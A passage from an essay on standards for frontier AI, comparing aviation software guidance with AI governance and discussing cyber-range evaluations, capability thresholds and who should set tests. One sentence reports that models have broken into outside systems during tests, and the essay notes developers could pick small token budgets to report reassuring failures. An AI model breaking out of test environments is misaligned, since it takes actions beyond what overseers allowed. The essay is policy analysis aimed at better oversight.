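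The delay therefore mainly affected companies that wanted to adopt the new techniques. They had to write project papers, and Hayhurst and Holloway noted that the FAA's closer attention to unfamiliar methods added time and expense. Many companies kept to older programming styles or left processor cores switched off. Better equipment may also have reached passengers later, but regulators still reviewed the equipment that flew.

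Developers of frontier models usually need no such approval. In Europe and the United States, they may have to publish a safety framework or report to a regulator, but they decide when to release a model. The public is therefore exposed to the model's capabilities while a committee is still drafting the standard. China is a partial exception, because the authorities assess generative AI services before their public launch.

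As an example with invented numbers, suppose a technology brings benefits of $100 million a year. It also causes $30 million of harm a year without a standard, but only $10 million with one.

| | Cost of each year's delay, harm of $30 million without a standard | Same, harm of $300 million without a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use it until the standard exists | $90 million in lost net benefit | $90 million in lost net benefit |
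| Everyone may use it at once | $20 million in avoidable harm | $290 million in avoidable harm |

When the harm is moderate, society loses more from a ban than from allowing release by default without a standard. The result reverses when the harm without a standard exceeds the benefit. People who want frontier models to require approval usually have this second case in mind, while their opponents are thinking of moderate harm. Aviation avoided much of the $90 million loss by approving individual projects before the standard existed.

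The two systems also put different pressure on companies. An aircraft supplier that can't easily use a technique until the guidance is finished has a strong reason to send experts to the committee. A frontier developer can sell its model in the meantime, so it loses little if the committee is slow. It may still want a standard to show regulators that it complies, but that is a weaker incentive than being unable to sell.

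Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, providers will have to show that a system meets the requirements before they put it on the market, much as in aviation. But when the standards were late, the EU postponed the requirements, so companies can keep selling systems without meeting them. Aviation regulators, by contrast, kept reviewing each project under the old standard while they waited for DO-178C.

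### A small sample with debatable dates

Three techniques in one industry are a small sample, and they are not fully independent. Object orientation and models got their final guidance on the same day because both supplements belonged to DO-178C, so anything that delayed the whole package counts twice. The sample also leaves out techniques that fitted the old standard easily, since they needed no supplement, so we can infer little from these lags about how standards cope with ordinary improvements. Machine learning is clearly one of the difficult techniques, because it undermines both traceability and test coverage.

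Aviation doesn't seem unusually slow compared with other fields. IEC's detailed report on object-oriented software came out more than a decade after DO-332, and the accounting boards' revenue rule and the successor to HTML 4.01 each took more than a decade. The car industry did better with models, but partly because of good timing. These examples aren't a random sample either, but they are some evidence that the delays in aviation weren't peculiar to one committee.

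The choice of starting date is a more serious objection, because it can change a lag by many years:

| Case | From commercial use | From the first written concern | From the start of formal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | 12–22 years | 11 years 11 months | Nearly 7 years |
| Model-based development | More than 20 years | 8 years 10 months | Nearly 7 years |
| Multicore, Europe | About 20 years | 7–8 years | 1 year 3 months |
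| EN 18286 | 7–16 years | About 5 years | 3 years 2 months |

Other dates between the ones in these columns are also plausible. Ruiz mentions that AdaCore added multicore support to its run-time software for embedded systems in 2010. If a regulator had written down its concerns then, the European lag would have been about twelve years, the same as for object orientation.

The ranking of the cases depends heavily on the starting date. Multicore processors are the fastest counting from the public consultation, but among the slowest counting from commercial use. The comparison with AI depends much less on the starting date. Every figure in the table except one is longer than three years, and that one leaves out at least five years in which the regulators had already written about the problem and agreed on most of the text.

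## Which parts of AI safety a slow standard can govern

If a committee starts a frontier AI standard in early 2027 and takes the full 36 months, developers will first apply it in 2030, to models that nobody has designed yet. Some requirements would survive that wait much better than others, as three sample clauses show:

- Name a person responsible for the decision to release a model.
- Test the model for dangerous cyber capability with a stated test.
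- Apply extra safeguards to any model above a stated score or amount of computing.

### Naming a responsible person

Rules about who is responsible for risk hardly depend on the technology. Under ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, its AI counterpart, top management is ultimately responsible for risk, and a separate body oversees how management handles it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found similar arrangements in developers' own frameworks. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the CEO whether certain safeguards are sufficient.

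A slow committee could still do useful work on how companies divide risk management duties and resource them, because a new model won't change the answers. There is little guidance on how to divide the duties in a company whose main product is frontier AI, or in one that sells many other things. Most of the frameworks are also vague about how much staff and money risk management should get.

The word "release" could become outdated, though, because a model can be dangerous before customers get it. Since 2023, models have broken into outside systems during tests, and Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to some internal uses. The clause would last longer if it covered every decision to give a model access to new users, tools or networks.

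### Testing with a stated test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their cyber capability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

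| Range | What it simulates | First success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Later in 2026 | A newer version of the same model, 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | Reported in December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs |

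AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April result, and Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the Cooling Tower result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to solve The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy cyber range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, according to the AI minister, nobody had expected a model to solve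 it until 2027.

A committee that wrote The Last Ones into a draft standard in April 2026 would therefore have chosen an outdated test by December.

A test can compare models only while some of them fail it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same arithmetic as for the runway detector, AISI can be 95% confident that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But a far more dangerous model would also score 12 out of 12.

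An old test still has some use as a minimum. A developer whose model solves The Last Ones can't plausibly claim that it has no dangerous cyber skills, and less advanced developers will reach that point after the leaders do. The greater danger is that a model looks safe because it fails a narrow test. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI warned at the time that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

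The result also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, each run may use. In April AISI allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. If a clause names a range but no token budget, a developer can choose a small budget and report a reassuring failure. The test setup also affects the result. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

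Adding harder levels can keep a test useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, so the test can still measure progress. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that a committee shouldn't base a requirement on the names of the levels.

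### A stated score or amount of computing

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists scores of 17.9% for the previous version, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

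In October 2025, a committee that wanted extra safeguards only for exceptional models might have set the limit at 10%, four times the best score at the time. Thirteen months later, all four of these models would have exceeded it. A 20% limit would have exempted the older version of Fable, and GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded it by less than one percentage point, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

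A limit that covers too many models restricts useful work. Anthropic already redirects many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, which affects legitimate researchers as well as attackers. The index also measures paid work, which is only loosely related to danger.

A cybersecurity score would be more relevant, but developers may not all use the same test. Anthropic's table includes CyScenarioBench, on which its strongest model scores 76.3% and OpenAI's scores 61%. According to a footnote, each laboratory's scores are based on different tasks, so a single legal limit of 70% would mean something different for each company.

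Computing is easier to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and no model can learn the answers in advance. But developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by half every year, an assumption chosen only for illustration, the model that first required 10²⁵ calculations would require

10²⁵ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

three years later. It would then be well below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although it would be just as capable. Training figures also leave out the computing a model uses while it works, which made a clear difference in AISI's ranges. A computing limit is therefore better for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous.

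### What Roberts and Ziosi propose

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi separate requirements that age slowly from those that age quickly. They want formal standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems and general practice. Industry consortia and government institutes would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as detailed methods for testing the newest models. A standard for advanced AI needs a more detailed layer below it, unlike one for shipping containers, which can contain everything a manufacturer needs.

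They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who are supposed to use them and people from rival organisations. The interviews support the proposal in three main ways:

- **Speed:** ISO's procedures and even its shortcuts are slow compared with AI development, and the shortcuts allow less scrutiny. One interviewee thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in a committee. Some said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions that were nearly settled.
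- **Participation:** small companies, civil society and poorer countries have too little influence. One interviewee contrasted experts paid by large technology companies to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five. Some companies place experts in several national committees, which helps them because each country has one vote. Yet OpenAI and some other frontier developers are largely absent.
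- **Adoption:** few companies use the international AI standards, although ISO/IEC 42001 is starting to spread. Companies face a confusing number of similar documents, and certificates for models that keep changing may soon lose their value.

The developers' absence is understandable, because a language model, unlike a web browser, works perfectly well without a common standard.

Roberts and Ziosi use fairness in language models as their detailed case study, but they say it isn't meant to represent every area. Fairness raises unusual problems because countries disagree about what it means. Under an American rule of thumb, an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. One interviewee said that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

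Disagreement about values is probably a smaller obstacle for cyberattacks than for fairness, since almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help criminals break into a hospital. Speed is a bigger problem, as AISI's ranges show. The proposal may therefore suit dangerous capabilities even better than fairness, though the interviews can't establish that. They also record opinions rather than measured adoption, for which no public data exist. ISO funded the research with a grant, though the findings are hardly favorable to ISO.

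### Fewer safeguards and empty procedures

If a formal standard only requires "a suitable cyber test", whoever writes the test decides which models count as dangerous. The test's writers may know more than a committee but answer to fewer people. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre on its ranges, and the centre reviewed the design of Zero Energy, but there was no vote on it by dozens of countries.

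Commercial interests are another concern. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would improve AI security. Specifications for red teaming at the highest level ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could gain customers if governments adopted the recommendation. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation where several co-authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. Disclosure and review make the advice more trustworthy, but a company in this position still shouldn't make the final decision on a compulsory test.

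Government institutes have less of a financial interest. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a Chinese model. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service NIST announced that month to grade models on exclusive data. If NIST keeps the data private, developers can't train their models on it, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. A government can also pressure its own institute, for example to go easy on a national company.

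Formal bodies aren't neutral either. The interviews describe committees in which a few companies have far more time and influence than anyone else. A slow committee that leaves the test to each developer also leaves the hard decision to a party with fewer safeguards than the committee has.

The other weakness, as with ISO/IEC 42001, is that a company can follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous model. For example, an executive can sign the form without understanding the test. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ISO 27001, the information security standard, and adds that a model's behaviour can change when users give it unfamiliar prompts.

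A standard can reduce this problem by linking the procedure to a result. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance how they will respond to each test result, such as by strengthening safeguards or not releasing the model, and explain how their limits relate to the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor could then object to a signature that contradicts the test result. But this works only if the test is current and someone other than the developer has set the limit.

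### Could the formal bodies speed up?

Perhaps the work doesn't need to be divided. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, suggested that a new standards body for advanced AI might be necessary. It would publish its documents for free and could start or update a standard very quickly. They wanted ANSI to accredit it so that its standards would carry the same authority as those of older bodies. Wasi and colleagues want to split standards into modules with version numbers, so that one part can change while the rest stays the same.

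Roberts and Ziosi doubt that existing bodies can reform so deeply without losing the careful procedures that make people trust them. A new body would avoid old habits, but it would face the same conflict between speed and broad agreement. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups of countries:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
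|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly American allies | High | Low | High |
| United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The broad membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

It considers the first group best for safety thresholds, the second for plans to deal with incidents and the third for subjects that benefit from wide participation. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and "low" seems to understate the expertise in SC 42. The pattern is still plausible, because a small group can agree on a threshold quickly, but Chinese developers have little reason to accept one that China had no part in setting.

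Formal bodies could work faster than they do now, but even a committee that produced a test in five months would have been only as fast as AISI was on Zero Energy, and that was too slow.

### Are standards the wrong tool for extreme risks?

A more basic objection is that standards usually follow good practice rather than create it. One commenter on the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues had written an earlier report on AI standards, and doubted that standards could easily influence the most advanced developers. Standards mainly help everyone else catch up with the leaders. That raises the general level of safety, but the worst risks may come from the leaders.

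Consensus also favours limits that most participants can already meet. Such limits may be acceptable for a product that occasionally injures someone, because the committee can tighten them after the first accidents, but they are a poor way to manage a risk that could kill millions of people the first time something goes wrong. Testing can't fully compensate, because even 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. A certificate might then make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

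O'Keefe and colleagues accept that standards bodies can be slow and that industry may capture them, but argue that lawmakers will use standards anyway, especially in the United States, where the law prefers private standards to government-written ones. If safety researchers stay away, other people will write the standards. American competition law also gives standards bodies special protection, so rival developers can work together on safety through them with less legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues want each standard to state how much it reduces the worst risks and to prohibit companies from treating a completed checklist as proof of safety.

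A standard can specify how to measure a dangerous ability, who must be told the result and what records to keep. But a legislature or regulator has to decide whether society accepts a small chance of a catastrophe, because the people who would suffer from it have hardly any seats on standards committees. Replacing standards with licences for frontier models wouldn't remove the need for technical rules, because the regulator would still need reliable tests.

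### Linking the two layers

The sample clauses could be divided between a formal standard and a faster document that the standard refers to:

| Subject | Formal standard | Faster document |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Who decides on release and internal use, and who oversees them | Nothing |
| Cyber test | Duty to use the current test and report every run | The range, the token budget and the number of runs |
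| Extra safeguards | The ability that requires them, such as breaking into a hardened network without help | The score that indicates this ability, and the computing level above which developers must test |

A standard that describes an ability in words can stay in force for years while the score that indicates that ability changes. Someone must be responsible for changing the score, and companies need to know when it can change.

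The regulator could appoint a government institute to choose the current version of the test. Private companies could build ranges for it, but they shouldn't set the score that triggers safeguards, since they sell services to the developers. The institute would publish its reasons and the interests of everyone who worked on the test. It should also have a formal seat on the standards committee, because Roberts and Ziosi found that such institutes appear to have weak ties to standards bodies.

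The institute needs more than a fixed schedule for updating its tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in three months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7. The institute should also start on a harder test as soon as the best model gets halfway through the current one. Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered this on The Last Ones, where it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished. A leak of the test, or a serious incident it failed to predict, should also prompt work on a harder one.

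Even an early start on the next test may fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so the range went from too hard to too easy between two models. The standard therefore needs a fallback rule for when the leading models solve the hardest available test and no replacement is ready. Developers would have to assume that their models have the dangerous ability and apply the safeguards, which would give them a good reason to help build the next test.

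Developers could appeal against a test they consider faulty or too strict, and researchers or consumer groups could appeal against one they consider too weak. A panel without members from developers or testing companies would decide within, say, 30 days. The new test would apply in the meantime, so that a company couldn't gain time simply by appealing. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that fair procedures can be used to cause delay.

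Such a panel could handle faults like the setup error in Zero Energy. If a developer argued that its model had succeeded only because of the extra access, the panel could order the institute to correct the range and repeat the test. Twelve new runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage at the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, and each would take less than a day.
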